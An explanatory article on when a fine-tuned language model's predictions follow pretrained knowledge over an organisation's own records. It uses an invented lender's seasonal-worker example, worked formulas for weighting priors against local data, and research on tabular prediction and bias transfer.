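# When pretrained knowledge overrides local fine-tuning data in credit, hiring, medicine and forecasting

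## Where a fine-tuned model's predictions come from

A large language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. An organisation can make a decision aid by taking a model that a developer has already trained on general text and training it further on the organisation's own records of past loans, hires or patients. Both the general text and the records then shape the model's predictions. Where they disagree, the predictions may follow either, which can determine who gets a loan or an interview.

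### From a table row to a score

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review written for policymakers, divides training into stages. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months. This produces a base model, which holds a great deal of information but does little except continue a text. Post-training comes second and includes supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the outputs that people prefer. A bank that licenses a finished model gets weights that both stages have shaped.

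Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one task, and it changes the model's weights again. Developers do some fine-tuning during post-training, but the fine-tuning that matters to a lender is its own, which uses local data, meaning records of the population on which it will use the model.

Prompting does not change a model's weights. The user writes a question and may put a few labelled cases, called in-context examples, before it. A model used only in this way is called a frozen model. Much of the published evidence comes from frozen models, and those results may not hold after fine-tuning. The common term "few-shot" can refer to either frozen or fine-tuned models, because some researchers train on the few examples and others do not, as Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt (2024) point out in *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*.

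Lenders and hospitals mostly keep tables, and a language model takes text, so someone has to turn each row into words. A row might become "age: 41, employment: seasonal, income: 23,000". Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues (2022), in *TabLLM*, wrote rows out as plain sentences and added a question, which for a loan would give:

> The age is 41. The employment is seasonal. The income is 23,000. The loan amount is 4,000. Will this borrower default? Yes or no?

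The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Suppose "Yes" gets 0.03 and "No" gets 0.22. Dividing 0.03 by their sum, 0.25, gives a default score of 12%. To fine-tune the model, the lender puts past borrowers' records into the same template, and training adjusts the weights to make the recorded answer more probable. The template's wording matters little once the model is trained on labeled examples. Hegselmann and colleagues compared nine formats and found that full sentences no longer had an advantage over a bare list once there were eight training examples.

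The words in the row matter much more. A conventional scoring model receives "seasonal" as an arbitrary code and learns how it relates to repayment only from the lender's records, whereas a language model was already trained on many other texts containing the word.

### A lender and its seasonal workers

In this example with invented figures, a small lender operates in a coastal town. Nationally, 12% of seasonal workers default on loans of the kind it makes. The town's hotels and cannery rehire the same people every summer, and these borrowers plan their repayments around that work. Of the lender's 2,000 past loans, 150 went to seasonal workers. Six of those (4%) ended in default, compared with 10% of the loans to other borrowers.

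The lender fine-tunes a language model on all 2,000 records. The model does well on most applicants, but it predicts an average default risk of 11% for seasonal workers. That is close to the national rate and nearly three times the rate the lender has seen, so some seasonal workers are denied loans they would have repaid.

Among the lender's seasonal workers, 4% default. This is the group's base rate, the probability of default before anyone looks at an individual's file. The model has the wrong base rate for them, and the lender wants to know where the error came from.

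### What can lie behind the score

General knowledge is the obvious possible source. Pretraining text contains many statements about seasonal work, irregular income and missed payments, and a model can learn the pattern without storing any particular borrower's record. Hegselmann and colleagues found something similar in T0, a model from 2022. Without training it further, they asked it which people in a US dataset earned more than $50,000, then ranked 106 features by how strongly each pushed its answers towards yes. Farming and fishing work ranked second from the bottom for the model and 98th in a regression fitted to the actual records, so the model had the direction right. Working without pay ranked last for the model but only 69th in the regression.

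Such associations form early. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 snapshots of models in training, comparing the probability each gave to a stereotyped sentence with the probability it gave to the same sentence with the stereotype reversed. In OLMo 2 1B (2025), the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply within the first 7% or so of pretraining. It was stronger where the stereotyped words occurred together more often in the training text, and later stages changed it little. The researchers propose that a model learns stereotypes the same way it learns the rest of the language. The evidence is correlational, but if they are right, nothing in pretraining separates a fact about seasonal work from a prejudice about seasonal workers. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) likewise traces cognitive biases, meaning systematic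 errors of judgement, mainly to pretraining. Bias transfer occurs when a biased association survives fine-tuning, which depends largely on what fine-tuning changes in the weights.

Memorisation, unlike general knowledge, is recall of particular records or outcomes from the training data. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) found in *Elephants Never Forget* that GPT-4 (2023) could reproduce two well-known public datasets in full. They then gave frozen GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 twenty in-context examples from various tables and asked for predictions. Small changes to digits and other reformatting lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points on average on tables the models had memorised, but did not lower it on new tables. The new tables also show the effect of general knowledge more clearly, because the models could not have memorised them. Replacing the column names with neutral labels (name hiding) and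 rescaling the numbers lowered GPT-4's accuracy on a recent income dataset from 0.78 to 0.57. These models are now outdated, but the contrast between memorised and new tables is still a good way to separate memorisation from general knowledge.

Memorisation probably doesn't explain the coastal lender's case, since its loan files were never on the public internet. It matters more when choosing a model by its published test results. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) found test tables in the training data of Tabula-8B (2024), a version of Llama 3 8B that Gardner and colleagues had fine-tuned on about four million tables. In forecasting, the same fault is called look-ahead bias. A forecast does too well in testing because the training data already contained the outcome.

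Post-training can also change a model's decisions. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models released in 2025 or later choose between pairs of invented job applicants. They tested a base and a post-trained version of each model, all with frozen weights. Post-training lowered the callback rate for older applicants by 3.6 percentage points overall, with a shift against them in eight of the ten models. Not all the changes were bad, since post-training also made the choices depend more on skills and experience. These results conflict somewhat with Yahia and colleagues' finding that post-training changes little, though the two teams used different models and tests. Bone and colleagues' shifts on race and gender also came largely from one or two outliers, so age may be the exception to a general pattern of little change.

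Post-training can also distort a model's confidence. A model is well calibrated if, among borrowers it gives a 10% chance of default, about 10% default. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. The paper cites 2024 work by OpenAI for the finding that instruction training and human feedback make calibration worse even as accuracy improves.

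The last source is the local data, which the lender hoped the model would use. Local data can outweigh the other sources. On a German credit dataset, T0 ranked borrowers barely better than chance before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on 32 borrowers brought it to about the level it reached with the full dataset. Hegselmann and colleagues also scrambled the column names so that each value appeared under the wrong heading. This hurt the model's performance when it had few training examples but made no difference when it had many.

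### Override and poor learning

The pretrained prior is what the model would predict from its training before it saw any local data. It combines general knowledge, memorised records and post-training habits. The lender can measure it by running its applications through the model from before fine-tuning. Suppose seasonal workers get an average score of 12%.

Override occurs when a fine-tuned model's prediction stays near the pretrained prior even though the local data support a different one. For example, in the lender's case, the prior is 12% and the figure from the local records is 4%, but the fine-tuned model predicts 11%.

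A model can also be wrong about seasonal workers because it learned the records badly, in which case its errors don't tend to be near the prior. It might score the group at 30% because of a handful of odd cases, or give every applicant the same 10%. A useful check is to fit a plain statistical model, such as a logistic regression, to the same 2,000 records. If that model scores seasonal workers near 4%, the pattern could be learned from the records. If the language model has also learned the lender's other local patterns and missed only this one, poor learning in general is a weak explanation. Stopping fine-tuning far too early is an exception, because it leaves the predictions for every group near the prior. That still counts as override, though more training may be enough to fix it.

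### What the usual measures show

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, can hide all of this. On one stroke dataset, Gorla and Puduppully found that Tabula-8B was right 94.9% of the time, the same as a rule that always gives the most common answer.

Researchers therefore often report AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two borrowers who defaulted have scores of 30% and 12%, and three who repaid have scores of 20%, 8% and 5%. The defaulter has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that ranked the seasonal workers perfectly would have an AUROC of 1 for them even if every score were three times too high.

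Group fairness measures compare what happens to different groups. The simplest is the difference in how often each group receives the favourable decision. If the lender approves 50 of 100 seasonal applicants and 75 of 100 others, the gap is 25 percentage points. This measure does not account for who would have repaid. Bone and colleagues' callback figures are of this type.

The equal opportunity gap is the difference between groups in how often people who merit the favourable decision receive it. Suppose 96 of the 100 seasonal applicants would repay and the lender approves 48 of those 96 (50%). Of the 100 other applicants, 90 would repay and the lender approves 72 of those 90 (80%). The equal opportunity gap is then 30 percentage points. If the lender approved exactly the people who would repay, this gap would be zero, but the approval rates would still differ, at 96% and 90%. The drawback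 in lending is that nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### Why start from a pretrained model

A lender could avoid override entirely by training a small model only on its own records, though organisations have reasons not to do this.

Labels are often scarce. Hegselmann and colleagues note that there are some 10,000 rare diseases, each with very few patients. They tested T0 on private US insurance claims, which the model is unlikely to have memorised, to predict which patients over 70 were near the end of life. With no labelled cases, the frozen model reached an AUROC of 0.70. Fine-tuned on 16 cases, it reached 0.74, against 0.65 for a logistic regression trained on the same number. With 256 cases, the regression scored slightly higher. The crossover size is the number of local examples at which relying on local data becomes more accurate than relying on the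 prior.

Records also contain free text. *Language Modeling on Tabular Data* (Ruan, Lan and colleagues, 2024) lists comments and descriptions among the contents of tables. A loan officer's note that an applicant has worked nine summers for one employer is the information the coastal lender needs, and a language model can use it without anyone first creating a column for it.

The records also leave some people out. A lender's files cover the applicants it accepted in the past, and a hospital's cover its own patients. Only outside knowledge can help with a kind of applicant the lender has never served.

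*TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model built for tables, reports that such models outperform language models adapted to tables when there are enough training data. Later work has also weakened some of the evidence for the adapted models. Gardner and colleagues reported that Tabula-8B, given up to 32 in-context examples from a new table, beat standard methods trained on the same number of examples by 5 to 15 percentage points. Gorla and Puduppully retested it on 165 tables and found that on yes-or-no questions its median gain over always giving the most common answer was 2.5 percentage points. A version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on general instructions, without any tables, achieved 92.2% of Tabula-8B's accuracy on standard classification.

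### When the prior deserves to win

Whether a pretrained prior helps or hurts depends on the strength of the local evidence. Suppose the coastal lender had only 20 seasonal borrowers on file and none had defaulted. If their true default rate were the national 12%, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing no defaults, so a score near 12% would be defensible. It is not defensible when six of 150 borrowers have defaulted, because the national rate would predict 18 defaults.

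Local samples can also be skewed, and then the prior may be more accurate even when the sample is large. Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, took 15 datasets, including credit and medical data, and removed certain kinds of people or ranges of values from the training portion. They measured how strongly a frozen language model associated each column with a good or bad effect on the outcome, then used those associations as starting assumptions for a regression. This recovered on average 42% of the performance lost to the skewed sample, with gains on 13 of the 15 datasets. Because a regression made the predictions, the result shows that the prior held useful information, but not that a fine-tuned language model would use it equally well.

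Local data can also override pretrained knowledge. In *Incorporating LLM Priors into Tabular Learners*, Zhu, Stanivuk and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, without fine-tuning it, to rank four types of chest pain by their link to heart failure. It put typical angina first and patients without symptoms last, which sounds sensible but did not match the records. A regression built on that ranking and fitted to 512 patients partly departed from it. On the same heart data, T0 without fine-tuning had done little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54. Hegselmann and colleagues suspected this was because the dataset included only patients eligible for a heart procedure, among whom a rule that holds for the general public could easily fail. Fine-tuning on 64 of these patients raised the AUROC to 0.91.

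## How much local data it takes to outweigh general knowledge

### Counting records

A simple way to combine a prior with local data is to treat the prior as a stack of records. Suppose a lender starts from a default rate of 10% and decides that this figure deserves as much weight as 200 past loans. That is the same as having 200 loans on file with 20 defaults. The lender then makes 100 loans of its own, and 25 of the borrowers default. Putting the two stacks together gives:

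> (20 + 25) / (200 + 100) = 15%

The estimate has moved a third of the way towards the local rate of 25%, because a third of the records are local. After 2,000 local loans with 500 defaults, the estimate is 520 / 2,200, or 23.6%. The prior still counts as 200 records, but that is now only one in eleven of the total.

The same calculation can be run in reverse to estimate the prior's weight from a model's prediction. For the coastal lender's seasonal workers, the prior default rate was 12%, six of 150 local borrowers had defaulted, and the fine-tuned model predicted 11%. The counting rule gives 11% only if the prior counts as 1,050 records, since (126 + 6) / 1,200 = 11%. The model is in effect giving general knowledge about seasonal workers seven times the weight of the lender's own records.

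Counting local records against the prior gives the right answer when the prior has the right weight and the records are a fair sample. A neural network doesn't compute this count, and its predictions may differ from that ideal. In fine-tuning, how far a prediction moves also depends on the number of passes through the data and the size of each adjustment to the network's weights.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven frozen models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families (2024) 100 flips of a coin, one at a time, and recorded the probability each model gave to heads after every flip. It compared these probabilities with those from the counting rule, using a prior of 50% worth two flips. The models usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller ones often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. Some of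 the smaller models also gave noticeably different answers when the same flips came in a single prompt, although the counting rule gives the same answer either way.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) reported more positive results. The frozen models it tested often started with a biased estimate of the coin, but given enough flips in the prompt, they updated roughly as the rule requires. Gupta and colleagues attributed most of the remaining error to that initial bias. This can't explain the overshooting in the larger models, because no single starting rate would pull one coin's estimate towards 0 and another's towards 1. These older models followed the rule only approximately, and neither experiment tested fine-tuning.

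### What a language model's prior is worth

The choice of 200 records in the lender's example was arbitrary. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measured the value of language models' general knowledge by asking six frozen models for 178 statistics about jobs, company finance and health, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Most of the statistics described random combinations of conditions, so the answers were unlikely to appear in any training text. The models gave each answer as a range of likely values, and the researchers compared the middle of that range with the average of a few real records.

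Most of the models were no more accurate on average than a five-record average. On health data, o4-mini (2025) was closer to the truth than a five-record average 74% of the time, but it beat a 30-record average 38% of the time. On job data, the figures were 37% and 9%. On company finance data, it beat each average about half the time, perhaps because a few enormous funding rounds can make even a 30-company average unreliable.

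These guesses were more useful when combined with records. On job data, o4-mini's prior combined with 30 records came closer to the truth than the records alone about 70% of the time, although the prior alone was almost always less accurate than the records. On company finance data, the combination was closer 82% of the time. On health data, adding the prior no longer helped once there were 30 records.

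The counting rule requires an estimate of how many records the prior is worth. A model's stated certainty is not a reliable source for that estimate, because models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy.

### How wrong a prior can be and still help

An inaccurate prior can still improve an estimate, because an estimate from a small local sample also has error. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) gives the exact trade-off between these two errors for a simple case.

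Suppose a lender wants to estimate one coefficient in a regression, meaning the amount by which the outcome changes when a feature such as income rises by one standard unit. Three quantities matter:

- s² is the noise variance, which measures how widely individual outcomes scatter around the general pattern.
- t² is the prior variance. A small t means a confident prior.
- d is the prior's actual error, the distance between its best guess and the true coefficient.

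The combined estimate is a weighted average of the prior and the local data, in which the prior counts for s²/t² records. With s = 1 and t = 0.2, that is 25 records. After n local records, the expected squared error of the combined estimate is:

> (s⁴d² + ns²t⁴) / (s² + nt²)²

The part with d comes from the prior being wrong, and the other part comes from noise in the local sample. An estimate from local data alone has an expected squared error of s²/n. Requiring the combined error to be no larger than this, and cancelling terms, leaves a short condition:

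> n(d² − 2t²) ≤ s²

If d² is no more than 2t², the left side is never positive and the prior helps at every sample size. Otherwise it helps only up to a crossover size of:

> n = s² / (d² − 2t²)

With s = 1 and t = 0.2, a prior that is off by 0.5 stops helping after about 6 examples, and one that is off by 0.3 stops helping after 100. A prior that is off by less than about 0.28 always helps, although the benefit becomes tiny as examples accumulate.

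Overconfidence in the prior is harmful. If the prior is off by 0.3, lowering t from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the crossover size from 100 examples to about 14. The prior is as wrong as before, but it now has the weight of 100 records, so the local data take longer to correct it.

The formula compares local data alone with local data plus a prior. If the prior is used *instead* of local data, the crossover comes much earlier. The prior's squared error is then d², which local data match at n = s²/d², or about 11 examples for an error of 0.3. Between 11 and 100 examples, the prior alone is less accurate than the local data, but adding it to them still improves accuracy. Renda and colleagues saw this pattern in the job data.

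The result depends on strong assumptions. The features must be orthogonal, meaning uncorrelated in the local sample, so that the lender can estimate each coefficient separately. The noise level must be known, and the relationship must be linear. Loan applications break the first assumption, since income, age and years in a job rise together. A lender also cannot know d without knowing the true coefficient. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding what matters than for calculating how many records to collect.

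### Comparison with good statistical methods

An earlier paper, *AutoElicit* (2024), prompted language models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo to act as experts and supply priors for predictive tasks, including one on private data about urinary tract infections. A statistical model with these priors needed fewer labelled examples to reach a given accuracy than one with an uninformative prior, which assumes almost nothing.

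An uninformative prior is a weak baseline, though. Statisticians with little data normally use methods that shrink every coefficient towards zero, on the assumption that most features matter only a little, and they use the data to set the amount of shrinkage. Compared with these methods, a language model's guess is useful only if it is closer to the true coefficient than zero is.

Zou and Liu made this tougher comparison. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (both 2026) a description of the task and its features, and asked for a best guess and a range for each regression coefficient. The language models received no records, and their weights stayed fixed. A regression then combined their guesses with 20 to 100 local records to make predictions. The table gives the change in prediction error relative to the best classical method, except in the last two rows, where the baseline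 is a plain prior centred on zero.

| Data | Model supplying the prior | Error with 20 records | Error with more records |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York house sales, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.8% lower | 2.2% lower at 50, no gain by 100 |
| California housing, partly simulated | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.2% lower | no gain from 35 |
| Diabetes progression | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.8% lower, within the margin of error | no clear difference at 50 |
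| California housing, real | Claude Opus 4.7 | 25% higher | 13% higher at 50 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.5% lower | no gain by 80 |
| Simulated data with random coefficients | Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% higher | about 10% higher at 50 |

The large loss on the real California data came from a few extreme houses in the test set. On houses within the range of the training data, the prior from Claude Opus 4.7 gave the lowest error. The breast cancer result depended on the model, since the prior from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite raised the error by 16%. The simulated data with random coefficients were a stress test in which general knowledge could be right only by luck.

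Zou and Liu then used a fixed rule to pick 18 more public datasets and repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With 20 records, the prior lowered the error on six datasets by 1.7% to 7.4%, made little difference on eight, and raised the error on the other four by 9% to 57%. Two of those four were simulated tables whose descriptions had little to do with how the data were generated. Using the data to decide how much to trust the prior removed most of the harm.

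Much of the error came from confusing a feature's overall association with the outcome with its effect when other features are held fixed. Seasonal workers, for example, tend to have lower incomes. A language model may give how much more often they default overall, but a regression that already includes income needs the difference in default rates between seasonal workers and other people *on the same income*. Using the overall figure counts part of the effect of income twice. On the partly simulated California data, this confusion accounted for 97% of the squared error in the prior from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On the real California data, giving the model the correlations between features and asking for effects with everything else held fixed made almost no difference.

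The models also made similar mistakes. Their errors had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.99, whether Zou and Liu repeated a question, reworded it or put it to the other company's model. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. Under the counting rule, 20 answers from a model worth five records are still worth about five records, and a lender that counted them as 100 would be badly overconfident. On the diabetes data, 90% ranges calculated as if the 20 answers were independent contained only 10% of the true coefficients. A second opinion from another language model is therefore weak confirmation, though Zou and Liu did not compare two frontier models with each other.

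### Frozen models against trained ones

Many organisations will either put a table row into a prompt and ask a language model for a prediction, or collect labels and train a conventional model, rather than build a regression around a language model's guesses. Ding (2026), in *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model*, estimated how many labels the conventional model needs to outperform the prompted one.

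The measurements came from a graduate course in which 126 students tested frozen GPT-4.1 nano and mini (2025) on 18 public business tables, covering tasks such as credit default, staff attrition and heart disease. They tried eight prompt set-ups with either zero or five in-context examples. A frozen model's error is the same however many records the organisation has, so it plots as a flat line. A trained model's error falls along a curve that Ding approximated as aN⁻ᵇ + c, where N is the number of training examples, a and b set the curve's height and steepness, and c is the error that remains however much data there is. The crossover is the value of N at which the curve meets the line.

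The amount of local data a trained model needs to match a frozen one can depend heavily on how good the frozen model is. Suppose the trained model's error after n local examples is an^(−b) + c, with invented values of a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.1. It then needs 100 examples to match a frozen model with an error of 0.20, but 400 if the frozen model's error is 0.15.

Ding compared each trained model with the best of the language model's eight prompt set-ups, chosen with hindsight, which favours the language model. The trained model still beat it with the available labels in 86% of the 70 reliable combinations of table and method. In 40%, it was already ahead at the smallest training size tested. Where it moved ahead only at a larger size, it needed a median of 5.9% of the training set. That percentage is about 47 labels on a table with 800 training rows and about 2,500 on the largest table in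 the benchmark.

The choice of trained model mattered a great deal. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, overtook the language model on every table except a synthetic one about staff attrition. In most cases where the trained model never caught up, it was a simpler method poorly suited to the data. A frozen model's win over a poor baseline is weak evidence of the value of its general knowledge.

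Two features of the test put the language models at a disadvantage. The models were small and cheap even for 2025, and a stronger model would push the crossover to a larger number of labels. The students also asked for a yes-or-no answer instead of a probability. When Ding asked for probabilities on ten of the tables, the median gain in AUROC was 0.04.

In *Do You Even Need More Data?*, Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026) used a stronger baseline for small samples. Their benchmark, TabLens, compares frozen language models with TabPFN-3 Plus (2026), a network pretrained to predict from small labelled tables. They conclude that a language model with no in-context examples (zero-shot) can be worth up to about 16 labelled examples, but 16 seems high given their detailed results. On 24 well-known tables, Qwen3-14B (2025) had an average AUROC of 0.733 without any labels, while TabPFN-3 Plus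 reached 0.721 with eight labels and 0.772 with 16. The smaller Qwen3-8B scored 0.700, equivalent to about four labelled examples.

The scoring also overstates how well the zero-shot models perform. TabLens subtracts any AUROC below 0.5 from 1, so that 0.4 becomes 0.6, because a user could reverse the ranking. But a user with no labels couldn't know that the ranking needed reversing.

In their benchmark, Grushina and colleagues recommend zero-shot prediction only for tables with an intrinsic dimensionality below about 9, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the rows vary. On simulated tables, Qwen3-14B's AUROC fell from 0.60 at a dimensionality of 5 to 0.56 at 9 and 0.52 at 32. These tables had no meaningful column names and the prompts did not describe the task, so the model had no general knowledge to apply and no way to tell which class was which. Some of the 0.60 may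 come from flipping rankings that were worse than chance. The limit of 9 is therefore only a rough guide, although it is reasonable to expect general knowledge to fail on complicated patterns.

More in-context examples did not close the gap with trained models in either study. Ding found that the first five examples lowered the error by a median of 0.06 and that further examples lowered it almost no more. Quadrupling the data halves the error that more data can remove for a typical trained model, but quadrupling the in-context examples reduced that error by less than 3% for the frozen models. In TabLens, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 0.784 with 16 examples to 0.801 with 64, while TabPFN-3 Plus's rose from 0.772 to 0.845. These frozen models clearly did not give the 64th record the same weight as the first, as the counting rule would. Hegselmann and colleagues' results with T0 on heart patients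 suggest that fine-tuning need not plateau in this way.

Language models do best with free text. Grushina and colleagues compared models on eight tables that included text such as product reviews, job adverts and medical abstracts. When they kept only the text, zero-shot GPT-4o mini (2024) scored 0.687, compared with about 0.54 for TabPFN-3 Plus with 16 labels. When they also kept the other columns, TabPFN-3 Plus was ahead, at 0.733 to 0.677. Results varied widely between tables. GPT-4o mini led by 0.886 to 0.677 at identifying the topic of medical abstracts, but was close to chance on student feedback, where TabPFN-3 Plus was almost perfect. A lender with loan officers' notes might therefore gain from a language model, but only if the notes contain information that the other columns lack.

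### What the model recognises

General knowledge can help only if something in the prompt connects it to the task. Zou and Liu tested this by hiding the feature names and the description of the data, and the entire benefit of the prior disappeared. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer every time, a coefficient of zero with a wide range, which is the plain prior a statistician would start from. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also answered with zero or nearly zero on all 28 problems. When the researchers forbade zero, its signs depended on the order of the columns, usually positive for the first, negative for the second and positive for the third, and were right 52% of the time.

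Column names had more influence than descriptions. When Zou and Liu kept the column names but gave each the wrong description, the prior from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite hardly changed on 17 of the 28 problems. When the names were meaningless, such as "X1", the model followed the wrong descriptions and the prior became harmful. A misleading column name is therefore a practical risk. If the coastal lender had a column called "seasonal" for the time of year of the application, a language model would probably treat it as a fact about the borrower's job.

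The feature names mostly supplied the direction of each effect. Zou and Liu made up three problems from formulas in physics and economics, described the settings without giving the formulas, and asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the coefficients. It gave the right sign to every relevant feature and zero to every irrelevant one, but the sizes were off. With 20 records, using these coefficients as a prior beat the best classical method on two of the three problems, by 5% and 7%, but the advantage was gone by 50 records. Knowing that irregular income raises risk is useful to a lender with no records, but the lender needs records to estimate the size of the effect among its own borrowers.

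Ding's results on names look quite different. Ding emphasises feature names in the abstract, but in the experiment, on six tables, hiding the names had weak and inconsistent effects. Changing the values had a large effect. When Ding replaced each number with its decile (0 for the lowest tenth, 9 for the highest), the frozen models' performance fell towards chance on the tables where they had done well. A logistic regression trained on the same deciles lost at most 0.09 in AUROC.

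The two findings are compatible. Zou and Liu removed the names and the description together and showed the model no records, so nothing recognisable remained. Ding changed one thing at a time, and a model that is given exact values and told the task is to predict diabetes may be able to identify the blood glucose column. Exact values also let it use familiar thresholds, which deciles hide. They could equally help it recall memorised rows from these famous tables, and Ding does not claim to separate the two explanations.

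TabLens tested the column names and the task description separately and together. With no in-context examples, each helped, and having both helped more. Qwen3-14B scored 0.596 with neither, 0.660 with the description, 0.678 with the names and 0.733 with both. With 64 examples, its gain from having both rather than neither fell from 0.137 to 0.026. GPT-4o mini, also with 64 examples, did worse with only the names or only the description than with neither.

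Grushina and colleagues suggest that partial context interferes with the examples. This could happen if a model sees columns called "age" and "income" without being told what to predict, treats the task as a familiar one, such as predicting who earns more, and applies associations that don't fit the examples. With neutral names, it can use only the examples. The differences were small and clearest in a model from 2024, so the effect may not matter much in current models. Written rules also worked less well without an explanation of the task. On tables that language models had generated along with decision rules, Qwen3-14B scored 0.645 with the rules alone and 0.862 when the prompt also explained the task.

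### When the prior helps

General knowledge is most likely to improve a prediction when the organisation has at most a few dozen relevant records, the columns have accurate and meaningful names, and the relationships that hold in general also hold locally. It is more useful alongside local data than in place of them. Free text can extend its usefulness. Comparing it with a weak statistical baseline can make it look more useful than it is.

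How much weight local data deserves depends on how many records bear on the particular pattern, which may be far fewer than the file contains. If only five of the coastal lender's 150 seasonal borrowers were also new to the town, general knowledge could still deserve most of the weight for newcomers.

None of the three main studies fine-tuned a language model. Ding used frozen models, as did Grushina and colleagues, while Zou and Liu used a language model only to supply a prior and then fitted a regression to the data. Their crossover sizes show when local data *should* outweigh general knowledge. Whether it does so in a fine-tuned model also depends on how training changes the weights.

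## What fine-tuning changes in a model and what it leaves in place

### Weights that the records never reach

Fine-tuning changes a weight only when the change would reduce the model's error on the training records, so some weights stay the same. This is easiest to see in a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability.

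Suppose a developer has pretrained a regression like this on national loan data. It uses two features: the number of late payments in the past year, and a "gig worker" flag, which is 1 for people who find their work through apps and 0 for everyone else. With invented weights, the model computes:

> score = −2.2 + 0.5 × (late payments) + 1.2 × (gig worker)

The predicted probability of default is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). The weight of 1.2 means that gig work multiplies the odds of default by e^1.2, or about 3.3.

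A lender fine-tunes this model by gradient descent, which goes through the records and adjusts each weight a little to reduce the error. For one record, the adjustment is:

> change in weight = −(learning rate) × (p − y) × (value of the feature)

Here y is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not, and the learning rate is a small number that sets the step size. Suppose a borrower with two late payments, who is not a gig worker, defaulted. The score is −1.2, so p is 0.23 and p − y is −0.77. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on late payments rises by 0.1 × 0.77 × 2, or about 0.15. The weight on gig work changes by 0.1 × 0.77 × 0, or 0.

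If none of the lender's 2,000 records is for a gig worker, the last factor is always 0, so the weight on gig work stays at exactly 1.2 however long training lasts. Suppose the constant has moved to −2.6 and the weight on late payments to 0.9. The model then predicts a 7% default risk for an applicant who has no late payments and isn't a gig worker. For the lender's first gig worker, also with no late payments, it predicts 20%, and the whole difference comes from pretraining.

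The 20% may be correct, since the lender has no evidence against it, but more records of the same kind would never change it. The counting rule gives the same result because the number of relevant records stays at zero. Testing the model on past borrowers would not reveal the problem either, because none of them were gig workers.

The same thing can happen to a feature that varies. Suppose none of the gig workers in the lender's records has a payslip and everyone else does. The "gig worker" and "no payslip" flags are then identical in every record, so each step changes both weights by the same amount. If the weights start at 1.2 and 0.2, and the total that fits the records is 0.4, each falls by 0.5, to 0.7 and −0.3. The total is now right, but the weights still differ by 1.0, as they did after pretraining, and that difference will affect the prediction for the first gig worker who has a payslip.

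In general, the total change in the weights is a sum of multiples of the training records, so any combination of features that never varies in the records keeps its pretrained effect. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) use this argument in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* to explain why a bias can outlast fine-tuning. When there are fewer records than features, some combinations always keep their pretrained effect.

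A language model is more complicated because it has no separate weight for gig work. Many words share the same weights, so training on seasonal workers may also change predictions for gig workers, making them more or less accurate. What the model learned about gig workers in pretraining therefore tends to survive fine-tuning, but may not stay exactly the same. The argument also doesn't fully explain the coastal lender's problem. The lender's records include 150 seasonal workers, so something else must have kept the model's predictions for them near the national rate.

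### Planted and natural biases in image models

In the founding experiments on bias transfer, Salman and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after adding a yellow square to some of the dog pictures. They then fine-tuned it on other collections without yellow squares. When they added the square to test pictures, the model made more mistakes than one pretrained on clean photographs.

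One fine-tuning method retrained only the last layer, so the model still described each picture with the features it learned in pretraining, and only the way it combined them changed. The other method retrained the whole network, which can change the features too, and this weakened the effect of the square but did not remove it.

The researchers next tried to correct the bias by adding yellow squares to randomly chosen fine-tuning pictures from every class, so that the square did not predict the class. Retraining the whole network on these balanced pictures removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not fully remove it.

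A bias about people was harder to correct. The pretraining set for a model that sorts faces into young and old had 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men, 1,000 old women and 4,000 old men. Salman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 other faces, 2,500 in each group. The model was still more sensitive to gender than one pretrained on balanced faces, even when they retrained the whole network.

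Fine-tuning can also leave in place biases that nobody planted. Models pretrained on ImageNet associate a chain-like pattern with fences and a yellow circle with tennis balls. Researchers fine-tuned such a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. When they laid a chain pattern over the test pictures, the model's predictions shifted heavily towards one class. A model trained only on CIFAR-10 was unaffected. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures but no fence or tennis ball class, so little in the fine-tuning data would have changed how the model responded to those patterns.

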